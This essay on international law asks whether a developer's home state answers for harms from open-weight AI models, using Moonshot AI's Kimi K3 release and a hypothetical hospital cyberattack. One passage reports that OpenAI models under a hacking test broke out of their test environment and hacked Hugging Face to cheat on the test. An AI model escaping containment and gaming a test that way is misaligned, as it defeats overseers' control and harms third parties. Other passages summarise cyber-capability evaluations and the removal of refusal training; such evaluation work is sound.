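# Home-state responsibility for harms from open-weight AI models

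## What it would mean for a state to answer for published model weights

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it consists of, so anyone can download and run it. Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China have all released models this way, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. A developer cannot take such a release back. If someone uses the model to do harm, the victims may live in a country that had no say in its release. Home-state responsibility is the idea that the state where the developer is based, and whose law it must obey, should answer to the injured state for that harm.

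International law already has rules on when a state answers for private activity, but they were developed for smelters, ships, militias and satellites. One hypothetical case, the hospital attack, is enough to test them. A company publishes a model's weights, and its home state does nothing to prevent the release. Criminals with no tie to any government then download the weights, alter the model and use it to shut down hospitals in another country.

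### What a release changes

Training sets a model's weights, which determine how the model responds to a user's input. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, reserve "open-weight" for models that anyone can download, modify and fine-tune (train further on new data). They avoid "open source" because developers who publish weights often keep back the training data and the full code, without which nobody can rebuild the model from scratch. The criminals in the hospital attack need only the weights, which are enough to run the model and change it.

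Four facts about published weights create the legal problem. The most obvious is that nobody can recall the copies. Even if the company deletes its download page, every copy on other people's machines will still work.

As a safeguard, developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the refusals depend on the same weights as the rest of the model's behavior, so anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort of doing this as minimal. They also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through ordinary fine-tuning, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

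The developer also does not see how people use the model. The model runs on somebody else's computer, and the developer has no log of what people ask it to do.

Finally, anyone can pass copies on, altered or not. A licence may forbid some uses, but the company can do little to enforce it. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence prohibited military use. The criminals may well have got their copy from someone who never dealt with the company.

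When a company serves a model from its own computers, the weights stay there and customers send requests over the internet. The company can keep records, close an account, fix a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model. Its control is far from complete, because users find ways around the safeguards of hosted models too, but it can still act after trouble begins, and a government can order it to. With published weights, a home state must take nearly all its measures to prevent harm before the weights are released. Afterwards it can do little more than warn other states and help them trace the attackers.

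The likelihood of such an attack is a separate question. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet witnessed widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against taking that as evidence of safety.

### Attribution, due diligence and liability without fault

A state can answer for private conduct in three ways, and the injured state has to prove something different in each.

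Under attribution, a private act counts as the state's own. When Iran's leaders endorsed and prolonged the militants' occupation of the United States embassy in Tehran, the occupation became an act of Iran.

Under due diligence, the act remains private and the state answers for its own failure to take reasonable measures. Albania had not laid the mines that damaged British ships in the Corfu Channel, but it had to compensate the United Kingdom because it had failed to warn of the mines.

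Under liability without fault, the state has agreed beforehand to pay for damage even if everyone took all possible care. For example, a state that launches a satellite owes compensation if the satellite falls on a foreign town.

Liability without fault is the easiest basis for an injured state's claim, since the state only has to show the damage and its cause. But this liability exists only where states have agreed to it. Attribution and due diligence belong to the general law of state responsibility, which does not depend on a special treaty.

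### The 2001 articles

The standard statement of that general law is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The General Assembly annexed the articles to a resolution in December of that year. The Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) explains the reasoning behind them. Courts and governments rely heavily on the articles, although they are not a treaty.

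Under article 1, a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits. Article 2 defines such an act as conduct, "an action or omission", that is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations. A state can therefore commit a wrongful act by doing nothing, and the International Law Commission (2001) observed that claims over omissions are at least as numerous as claims over positive acts. Whether the injured state must also prove fault or damage depends on the obligation in question. Under article 3, the home state cannot defend itself on the ground that its own law allowed the release.

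The articles contain no duties about pollution, weapons or software. International lawyers call such duties primary rules. The articles contain only secondary rules, which set out what follows when a state breaks a primary rule. The injured state would therefore have no case over the hospital attack under the articles alone. It would first need a primary rule that obliged the home state to do something about the model.

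### Why the attack is not the home state's act

Private conduct is not attributable to a state by default. The International Law Commission considered making a state answer for everyone linked to it by nationality, residence or incorporation, and gave two reasons against it: responsibility should attach to what the state does as an organisation, and people who act on their own account are not the state's instruments. The Commission's articles on state responsibility list exceptions, four of which could matter here. Each needs to be tested against both the company's release of the weights and the criminals' attack.

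Article 4 covers state organs. If a ministry's own laboratory published the weights, the release would be an act of the state, even if the laboratory had acted commercially.

Article 5 covers bodies that exercise governmental authority under the state's law. The Commission's example is a railway company with police powers. The company's conduct counts as the state's when it exercises those powers, but not when it sells tickets. Permission under general regulation is not enough, so a government does not make a developer its agent by examining a model and licensing its release. This is probably the better rule, because the opposite one would give governments a reason not to examine models.

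Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. State ownership alone is not enough. When a state-owned Iranian oil company seized property, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal declined to attribute the seizure to Iran because there was no proof that the state had used its ownership to direct it. Similarly, a model's release would not be attributed to a government merely because it owns shares in the developer, unless it used those shares to order the release. Even then, the attack would not be attributed to the government, because it ordered only the release and the instructions must concern the very conduct that the injured state complains of.

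The central issue in the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986) was how much control article 8 demands. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, the rebels who fought Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua wanted it to answer for their killings and kidnappings. The Court held that even a decisive part in funding the force, choosing its targets and planning its operations was not enough to make the United States responsible for those abuses. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the contras committed them.

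The United States still had to answer for its own conduct, including a manual that the CIA had supplied to the contras in 1983. The manual advised, among other things, the "neutralization" of local judges and officials. The Court held that the United States had encouraged breaches of humanitarian law by producing and distributing it, but that the breaches themselves were the contras' own acts. The manual is the closest thing in the case to a published model, because other people took the know-how and used it for their own ends. But a state agency wrote the manual and gave it to a force already accused of atrocities, whereas the home state in the hospital attack neither made the model nor knew the criminals.

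International courts have disagreed over whether to use effective control as the test. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred "overall control", a test based on a state's control of an armed group as a whole. In 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the genocide at Srebrenica, the International Court of Justice kept effective control as its test for whether the killings were Serbia's acts. The choice hardly matters for published weights, because even overall control requires a state to help plan and supervise a group's operations, not just finance and equip it. A home state that merely let a company publish a model has not even financed such a group.

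That leaves article 11, under which a state becomes responsible for private conduct if it acknowledges and adopts that conduct as its own, as Iran did with the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran. Approval alone is not enough. A minister who praises a model as a national achievement has not adopted its release, let alone what criminals later do with it.

### What due diligence asks

So if the home state answers for the hospital attack at all under the general law, it will be for its own lack of care. The case against Serbia ended this way. Serbia was not liable for committing genocide, but *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007) reports that Serbia had broken the Convention by failing to prevent the killing of over 7,000 Bosnian Muslims.

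Due diligence is an obligation to take reasonable measures against a harm. A state breaches it by being careless, and harm alone does not prove carelessness. After gunmen murdered the members of a border commission in Greece in 1923, jurists appointed by the League of Nations advised that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take "all reasonable measures" to prevent it and to pursue the criminal. Courts have since made the standard more specific, often in disputes over cross-border pollution. In the Serbian case the Court added that what a state must do varies with its capacity to influence the people concerned. A home state has a great deal of influence over a company that must obey its laws and none over unknown criminals.

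It is less clear whether every state owes this care in every field. Mackenzie-Gray Scott's *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law* (2021) describes the conventional view that due diligence exists only as part of particular primary rules, and notes that the 2001 articles contain no provision on it. The paper argues that due diligence should become a general secondary rule for private conduct, which would help an injured state considerably. On the conventional view, an injured state still has to find a primary rule that covers the release of software.

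Timing is a further difficulty, because under article 14 a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. With weights, that could be years after the careless decision, and a court would have to judge what was reasonable at the time of release, when the home state could still act. Boutin gives some support for looking that far back in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, where she argues that a state can incur responsibility before anyone deploys a system, if it fails to ensure that developers build it to comply with the state's obligations. But she is writing about AI that states develop or buy for their own forces, and a private company's release is less closely connected to the state.

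### What the responsible state would owe

Article 31 requires a responsible state to make full reparation for the injury its wrongful act caused, including material and moral damage. The state cannot restore the earlier situation by withdrawing the weights, so in practice reparation would mostly mean money, perhaps with assurances about future releases.

On the International Law Commission's reasoning, a careless home state would owe the full cost of the hospital attack, less any part due to negligence in the injured state, such as hospitals ignoring known security holes. The Commission found no support in international practice for reducing reparation because someone else also caused the damage. The United Kingdom, for example, recovered its whole claim from Albania. The Commission thought full recovery should follow even more clearly where the other cause is a private person.

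In the Serbian judgment, by contrast, the Court awarded Bosnia no compensation for the failure to prevent genocide, because Bosnia had not proved that Serbia would have averted it by acting diligently. A state injured through the use of an open-weight model could easily face the same problem. The home state would reply that the criminals could have used another published model, and that reply might well succeed if models of similar ability were already available.

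### Suing the company instead

A state responsibility claim is brought by one government against another under international law, and it is separate from a lawsuit against the developer. A hospital or its patients could sue the company for negligence or for a defective product, in their own country or in the company's. National law would decide that case, and the home state would not be a party. Both claims can proceed at the same time, and neither depends on the other. A company may owe damages even if its home state took every reasonable precaution, and the state's courts may find the company blameless even if the state was careless. The practical reason to involve the state is that the company may be unable to pay, or may have no assets where the victims can reach them.

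### Rules made for open weights

Özcan and colleagues reviewed the European Union, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and international forums in mid-2025, and found no international consensus on how to govern open-weight models. The most recent major event in their account of the international landscape is the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, which produced a declaration with 64 signatories, not including the United States or the United Kingdom. The declaration endorsed open-source AI but did not address the particular problems of advanced models. Their account of the international landscape includes no treaty or ruling that makes a state responsible for a release. Because the review covers policy rather than case law and is more than a year old, it is decent evidence that no such rule existed in mid-2025 and weaker evidence about the present. States remain free to create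 such a rule, and under article 55 it would displace the general ones. Without one, an injured state would have to base its claim on a duty that states accepted with some other activity in mind.

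## The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced the large language model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Four days before publication, British and American government testers reported that the model could attack a weakly defended computer network on its own. China, the home state, therefore had a public warning while it could still have delayed the release.

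### The announcement

K3 was the largest open-weight language model at the time. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) put it at 2.7 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4. Moonshot's figure for K3 is 2.8 trillion. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that one general ranking placed K3 third among all models and another placed it second. Moonshot wrote that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose weights are private.

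For the first eleven days, K3 was available only as a hosted service. Moonshot had promised to release the weights on 27 July, but it could still have decided not to, or its government could have stopped it.

### The British and American tests

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3. On 23 July they published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which is based mainly on two tests.

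Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Its 41 tasks use recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets credit for intermediate results, such as making the program crash. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to TechInformed, the attacker surveys the network, steals credentials, moves from machine to machine and then extracts data. K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

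The testers compared K3 with leading US models and with the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in cyber tests as of June. The average ExploitBench score for the US models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
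| Tasks with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The two best US models had completed it in six and seven. Even a one-in-ten success rate is worrying, because a criminal can try many targets and needs only some attempts to work.

The simulated network, however, was an easy target. It had no defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a way through. The testers also gave K3 its initial access. They concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it to and gave it such access. Some hospitals probably fit that description, but the test is poor evidence that K3 could attack a hospital with a competent security team.

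UK AISI and CAISI also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. For the comparison with US models, the testers switched off some of those models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from them than the scores suggest. K3 gave its help with its safeguards in place, so criminals might have had little need to remove them.

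The assessment was preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, the agencies ran only some of their tests. They revised the published page on 12 August, so a state that relied on it as a warning would have to show what it contained in July.

### The weights and the October version

*Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported that Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face, a US site where developers share models, along with a technical report. The licence allows anyone to use, alter and redistribute the model, subject to commercial conditions. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, a business that sells access to K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its group's revenue passes 20 million dollars in twelve months. On the day of the release he found seven providers already offering K3 through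 OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, so an order to Moonshot to shut down its own service would by then have achieved very little.

In October Moonshot took a precaution with its next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with much more training on top. The company removed cyber-related data from that training but kept general coding tasks, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

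Moonshot measured the effect with its own exploit test. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the test gives the model the source code of real software, such as the Linux kernel, and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. To pass, the model must achieve arbitrary code execution within three attempts. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the original K3, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The released model is therefore far better at hacking than K3, and its skills are "reduced" only in comparison with what Moonshot would otherwise have published.

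Moonshot went ahead with publication. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face.

The October release is relevant to a claim of carelessness because it shows that a developer can measure a model's offensive ability before publication and lower it somewhat, so a home state could require both. It also shows that the filtering has fairly little effect. A government that required it and then approved the release would still have allowed the publication of a model that solved four in five of the exploit tasks.

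Investigators do not appear to have traced any real attack to K3, though the question is open. Criminals already use AI agents. In September, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reported on a credential theft by such agents, and Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, describes a ransomware attack that a human and an AI agent carried out together. These cases are evidence that the general threat is real, but not that attackers have used K3. Tracing an attack to a particular model will often be difficult, because the developer has no record of what attackers do with a model on their own servers.

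### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

Open weights also helped a victim of hacking in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models, with safeguards off, when the models broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in with leading closed models, but their safeguards interfered. The analysis required sending the models real attack commands, and the providers could not tell a victim from an attacker.

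Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own hardware. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct what had happened. The job took hours instead of the usual days, and no sensitive data left the company.

A home state accused of carelessness could fairly cite this episode, because a duty to take reasonable measures has to allow for the measures' drawbacks, and a ban on open weights would have taken away the tool that worked. That tool was GLM-5.2, which was already public and scored well below K3 in the cyber tests. The episode is therefore stronger evidence for keeping capable open models available to defenders than for letting developers publish each more powerful model whenever they choose.

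### What Beijing knew and could have done

China's government had publicly encouraged openness. In a speech that July, President Xi Jinping said that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading this as approval of open weights regardless of risk. In the same speech, Xi called for "security and controllability" and for better measures against loss of control. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and security and has not yet decided how to balance them.

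He writes that the Chinese government "certainly has the ability" to stop a company from releasing weights, by legal or other means, and infers that officials did not regard the open release of K3 as an unacceptable risk. That is plausible, but he infers it from their inaction, and officials who never looked closely at K3 would not have intervened either. The difference could be important in a claim, since a considered decision to accept a risk is easier to defend than a failure to examine it.

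Some evidence suggests that Chinese officials had the general problem in mind. Uren wrote on 24 July, three days before the weights came out, that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. Webster suggests that officials might have felt able to wait because Chinese models are roughly six months behind American ones. They may expect any new danger to appear in the United States first, which would give them time to block later releases.

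It is uncertain whether anyone in the Chinese government read the assessment of K3 before 27 July. The assessment was public and two foreign governments had put their names to it, so an injured state would have a decent argument that China should have known. China could reply that the assessment was mostly reassuring, because it rated K3 well behind models already on the market. This reply is only partly convincing, because the stronger models were closed and their developers could cut off a user or withdraw the model.

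Four days would have been enough time to order a postponement, though not to retrain K3 without the cyber data. Moonshot could have kept selling access to the hosted model during the postponement.

### Why the release was not China's act

Moonshot is a private startup, and nothing in the public record of the release suggests that it was exercising governmental powers. The release would therefore count as China's own act only if the state had instructed the company to publish the model, or had directed or controlled its publication.

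Xi's remark is the most obvious evidence of an instruction, but it is weak evidence because it set out a general policy and left companies to decide what to publish. Alibaba was able to depart from the policy and return to it as it liked, which makes the policy hard to describe as an order. Earlier in 2026 it kept the most powerful version of its Qwen 3.6 series on its own service, probably for business reasons in Webster's view, and then went back to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8.

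The argument from control has a different weakness. Article 8 is about control that a state actually exercises over the conduct, and China did not use its power to stop the release. Governments generally have some power over the companies on their territory. If unused power were enough for attribution, almost everything a company did would be an act of its state, and the rule that private conduct is not attributable would mean very little.

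If encouragement counted as instruction, the United States would also be responsible for American open-weight releases. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was backing open-weight models even as it accused Chinese companies of theft.

New evidence could change the conclusion about the release. For instance, an official order to publish K3 would probably make its publication China's act. It would not make a later attack China's act, just as the CIA's manual did not make the contras' abuses acts of the United States. An injured state would do better to argue that China was careless, and China's failure to use its power to stop the release would support that argument.

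### The dispute over where K3 came from

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, or training on its outputs, to help build K3. He also alleged that the company had gained access to restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, noted that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. CyberScoop reported that he also did not explain how the US government had learned of the alleged distillation.

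China rejected the accusation and insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Defending a company in this way does not adopt its release as an act of state. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reported a post by a Moonshot employee, who wrote that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so copying Fable would have meant building a frontier model in 15 days. That is a good objection to the idea that K3 is mostly a copy, but it does not rule out a smaller contribution from Fable late in training.

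Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers were divided over the timing and that several pointed to the lack of evidence. Dean Ball of OpenAI, a company that has reason to oppose distillation, did not think it could explain K3's performance. The Decoder suggested that K3's cyber results might support the accusation. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would be good at general tasks and worse at exploits, which is roughly K3's profile. But a model whose developer had done less training on security tasks would have the same profile.

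If the accusation were true, some of K3's ability would have come from an American company, and China might argue that the United States should share the blame for any harm. China would still be the home state, because Anthropic did not publish K3 and, on the American account, was a victim. Tying responsibility to publication is also more practical, because everyone can see who published a model, while the origin of its abilities may be disputed for years.

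### The facts of the hospital attack

The hospital attack is hypothetical. Its timing follows K3's, but the states, the victims and the losses are imaginary.

A company in State A publishes the weights of an advanced model. Four days earlier, a public evaluation reported that the model could attack weakly defended networks on its own and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. State A has the power to delay the release but does nothing. Criminals in State C download the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model on rented servers in State D. They use it to shut down hospitals in State B, which lose 200 million dollars. No government ordered the release or had any part in the attack.

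| State | Connection with the attack |
|---|---|
| State A | Home state of the company that published the weights |
| State B | Injured state, where the hospitals are |
| State C | Where the criminals are |
| State D | Where the rented servers are |

The rented servers are realistic for a model of K3's size, since running the most capable open models at full capacity can require hardware worth millions of dollars. They also involve a fourth state, which might be able to shut the attack down. The fixed loss makes it possible to compare rules that limit compensation with rules that do not.

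The example assumes that the attack succeeds, but K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts on a network without defenders. The example also doesn't address whether the criminals could have done the same with another published model. In July, State A would have had some trouble using that defence for K3, because the testers had found K3 clearly ahead of GLM-5.2. The defence would be much stronger for K3.1 Pro, because DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's own exploit test, nearly five points higher than K3.1 Pro.

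## Pollution across borders and the duty to prevent harm

State B needs a rule that obliged State A to do something about the model before the company published it. The best-developed candidate, which comes from disputes over pollution, requires a state to take reasonable care to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm in other countries. This duty suits the hospital attack in that it covers private companies whether or not the state ordered or controlled what they did, but it is much less certain that it covers software.

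### The Trail smelter

Lawyers usually trace the duty to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, about ten miles north of the US border. Its sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops, trees and soil in Washington State. In 1931 the International Joint Commission, a US-Canadian body, assessed the damage at $350,000, and Canada agreed to pay, although a private company owned the smelter. The Commission allowed nothing for the trade local businesses said they had lost, according to the United Nations' summary of its report.

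The fumes continued, and the two governments went to arbitration. The three arbitrators made two awards, both included in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941). In 1938 they granted another 78,000 dollars for damage between 1932 and 1937. In 1941 they found no new damage but held Canada responsible in international law for the smelter's conduct. They wrote that a state may not use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing". They also limited the smelter's emissions and held that compensation would be due for any later damage, even if the smelter kept to the limits.

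The Trail Smelter award is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The arbitration agreement assumed that Canada would pay for any damage the arbitrators found, so they never had to decide whether an unwilling state must pay for a private company's pollution. Lawyers still disagree about whether Canada was held responsible for failing to control the smelter or simply for the damage. The harm was also unusually easy to trace, because the fumes came from one large source and drifted down one valley.

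### Two mills and a road

Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on its bank of the River Uruguay, opposite Argentina, without first informing the two countries' joint river commission, as a 1975 treaty required. The Spanish sponsors of one mill abandoned it in 2006, as Maljean-Dubois and Richard recount, but the other went into operation. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and notify, but not its duties to protect the river.

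Argentina lost its pollution claim because the Court found "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had failed to act with due diligence (quoted in Cariboni, 2010, *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*). The Court refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill or pay compensation, and treated its declaration of the breach as a sufficient remedy.

The judgment matters beyond that river because the Court held that general international law, not only the treaty, may now require an environmental impact assessment before an industrial project that could do significant harm across a border.

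Five years later the Court applied that requirement in two cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, which it decided together. Nicaragua had dredged the San Juan River, which runs along part of their border, and had dug channels on land that the Court found to be Costa Rican. Costa Rica had built a road of about 160 kilometres, much of it beside the river. The Court found that the dredging carried no risk of significant harm to Costa Rica, so Nicaragua did not have to assess its environmental effects. The road did carry a risk of significant harm to Nicaragua, and Costa Rica had broken international law by starting work without an assessment. Its later studies did not make up for this. But Nicaragua could not prove that the road had caused significant harm, and its only remedy was again a declaration.

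In 2018 the Court ordered Nicaragua to pay about 379,000 dollars over the channels, the Court's first award of compensation for environmental damage. The award is of little help in judging a state's responsibility for private companies, because Nicaragua dug the channels itself, on its neighbour's territory.

Under both judgments, a home state can break the law by skipping an assessment even if nobody can prove any damage, but an injured state can expect very little compensation for such a breach.

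### The climate opinion

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave the General Assembly an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but this one is the Court's fullest account of the duty to prevent harm. The Court applied the duty to greenhouse gases, which mix in the atmosphere and harm everyone. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to another, such as fumes or dirty water.

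The Court also addressed the objection that private companies produce most emissions. The duty requires a state to regulate private companies, so the state's own failure to regulate is the wrongful act, whether or not the companies' conduct is attributable to the state. A home state's failure to regulate a model developer would also be a wrongful act, if the duty covers AI models at all.

### The procedure in the 2001 articles

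The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) describe what a careful state does before it lets a dangerous activity begin. Unlike the articles on state responsibility that the Commission finished in the same year, they contain primary rules.

The prevention articles have modest legal status. The General Assembly took note of them (Pemmaraju, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, 2023). The International Law Commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them. They count mainly as evidence of custom, the unwritten law that states make through their practice, and the Court cited them in its climate opinion.

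The articles apply to lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm in another country, whether or not the two countries share a border. Significant harm is more than detectable but need not be serious. The risk may be a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disaster. The articles do not cover a very low probability of harm that is significant but not disastrous.

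For any activity above that threshold, the state must first obtain an assessment of the possible harm abroad to people, property and the environment. The company may do the assessment itself, but the Commission expected the state to name an authority to evaluate it and to accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions.

The company then needs the state's permission for the activity and for any major change to it. If the company breaks the terms, the state must act, withdrawing permission if necessary. Withdrawing permission achieves almost nothing once a model's weights are published, because people can keep using the copies they have already downloaded.

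If the assessment shows a risk, the home state must notify the countries likely to be affected and send them the technical information on which the assessment is based. They have up to six months to reply, and the home state may not decide whether to permit the activity until they have done so. Any of them can ask for consultations, in which the governments look in good faith for acceptable precautions and weigh the danger against the activity's benefits, the cost of prevention and the alternatives. None of them has a veto, so if the talks fail, the home state may still let the activity go ahead, as long as it takes the others' interests into account.

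A country that has received no notice can ask for one if it gives documented reasons for its concern. During the consultations that follow, it can ask the home state to suspend the activity for a reasonable period.

The Commission had factories and dams in mind, and its six-month timetable would be hard on AI developers. Moonshot published K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model. Webster estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by roughly six months, so a model could lose much of its commercial value during the wait. A published model could also do harm in any country, not just in a few neighbouring ones as a factory might, and State A could hardly consult every other government separately. The Commission suggested that states could share information through an international organisation when many countries are concerned, and only a similar arrangement would probably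 work for models.

### What makes the duty stricter

The care that due diligence requires depends most on the gravity of the possible harm. The International Law Commission wanted much more care for activities that rarely go wrong but are catastrophic when they do. A model that can help shut down hospitals therefore calls for more scrutiny than one that only writes poetry, even if neither developer expects trouble.

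The harm must also have been foreseeable. The test is what a properly informed observer should have known, so a state is not responsible for consequences that no such observer could have anticipated. But the state has a continuing duty to find out which activities on its territory are dangerous, so its officials' failure to examine a model before release could itself be a breach.

Scientific knowledge raises the standard further. The International Court of Justice held in its climate opinion that states must actively seek the information they need to judge a risk, and that they must do more when generally recognised evidence shows that significant harm is highly probable. It called the standard for the climate "stringent", relying on decades of research and the reports of the UN's climate panel. The evidence about open-weight models is much thinner. For K3 it consisted largely of a preliminary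 assessment based on two tests, so an injured state could not simply assume that the climate standard applies.

The Court also expects more from states with greater resources, and it looks at each state's actual circumstances instead of sorting states into developed and developing. A country with companies that can train a leading model will usually have people who can test one. But this standard leaves a gap, because a developer might move to a small country that lacks the experts and money to supervise it. The Commission responds that even poor states owe basic vigilance and monitoring.

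States are also expected to use readily available technology. Before a release, this would include testing the model for hacking ability and perhaps filtering its training data, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro.

A state cannot excuse itself by pointing to gaps in its own law. The Commission's commentary cites the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872. A British shipyard had built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy, which used it against American merchant ships. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic concerns. The tribunal found this standard too narrow because it overlooked a state's obligation to amend inadequate laws. Columbia Law School finds the same approach in the recent climate opinions, which do not leave due diligence largely to a state's own discretion.

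### Precaution

Governments often have to decide before the evidence is complete. Under the form of the precautionary principle that states adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

The International Court of Justice treats precaution as a guide to what due diligence requires, not as a separate obligation. It agreed with an earlier opinion of the law of the sea tribunal that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". Precaution therefore lowers the amount of evidence that should prompt a government to act, but not the amount an injured state needs in court. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court rejected Argentina's argument that precaution shifted the burden of proof to Uruguay.

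The precautionary principle applies well to open-weight models because publishing weights is irreversible. A short delay to finish testing is a small burden by comparison. A permanent ban is harder to justify, because the principle calls for cost-effective measures and a ban would also deprive defenders such as Hugging Face of open models.

### Whether the duty covers software

The 2001 articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The International Law Commission explained that the activity must have a physical quality and that the harm must result from that quality. It gave the example of a stockpile of weapons. The articles cover the danger that the stockpile will explode, but not the danger that someone will use the weapons in a war, because that use does not result from storing them.

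A published model is harder to bring within the articles than the stockpile, because a file of numbers cannot explode. The hospital attack may well have physical effects, such as patients who die because machines stop working. But those effects come from what criminals decide to do with the model, which is the kind of link that the weapons example excludes. Removing the word "physical" would therefore not be enough to bring the attack within the articles, because the Commission's reasoning would also have to cover deliberate misuse by strangers.

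The court decisions are limited in a different way, because they concern the environment. Even the climate opinion, which extended the duty considerably, refers throughout to environmental harm. No decision described above applies the duty to information.

There is a reasonable case for extending the duty anyway. The Commission said it chose the physical test to keep its subject "within a manageable scope", and mentioned harm from monetary and social policy as an example of what it wanted to exclude. That drafting decision does not show that customary law has the same limit. The environmental duty grew out of the wider principle that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states. The Court applied that principle to naval mines in the Corfu Channel case. The reason for the duty also applies to models, because the home state can control the activity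 while people elsewhere suffer the harm.

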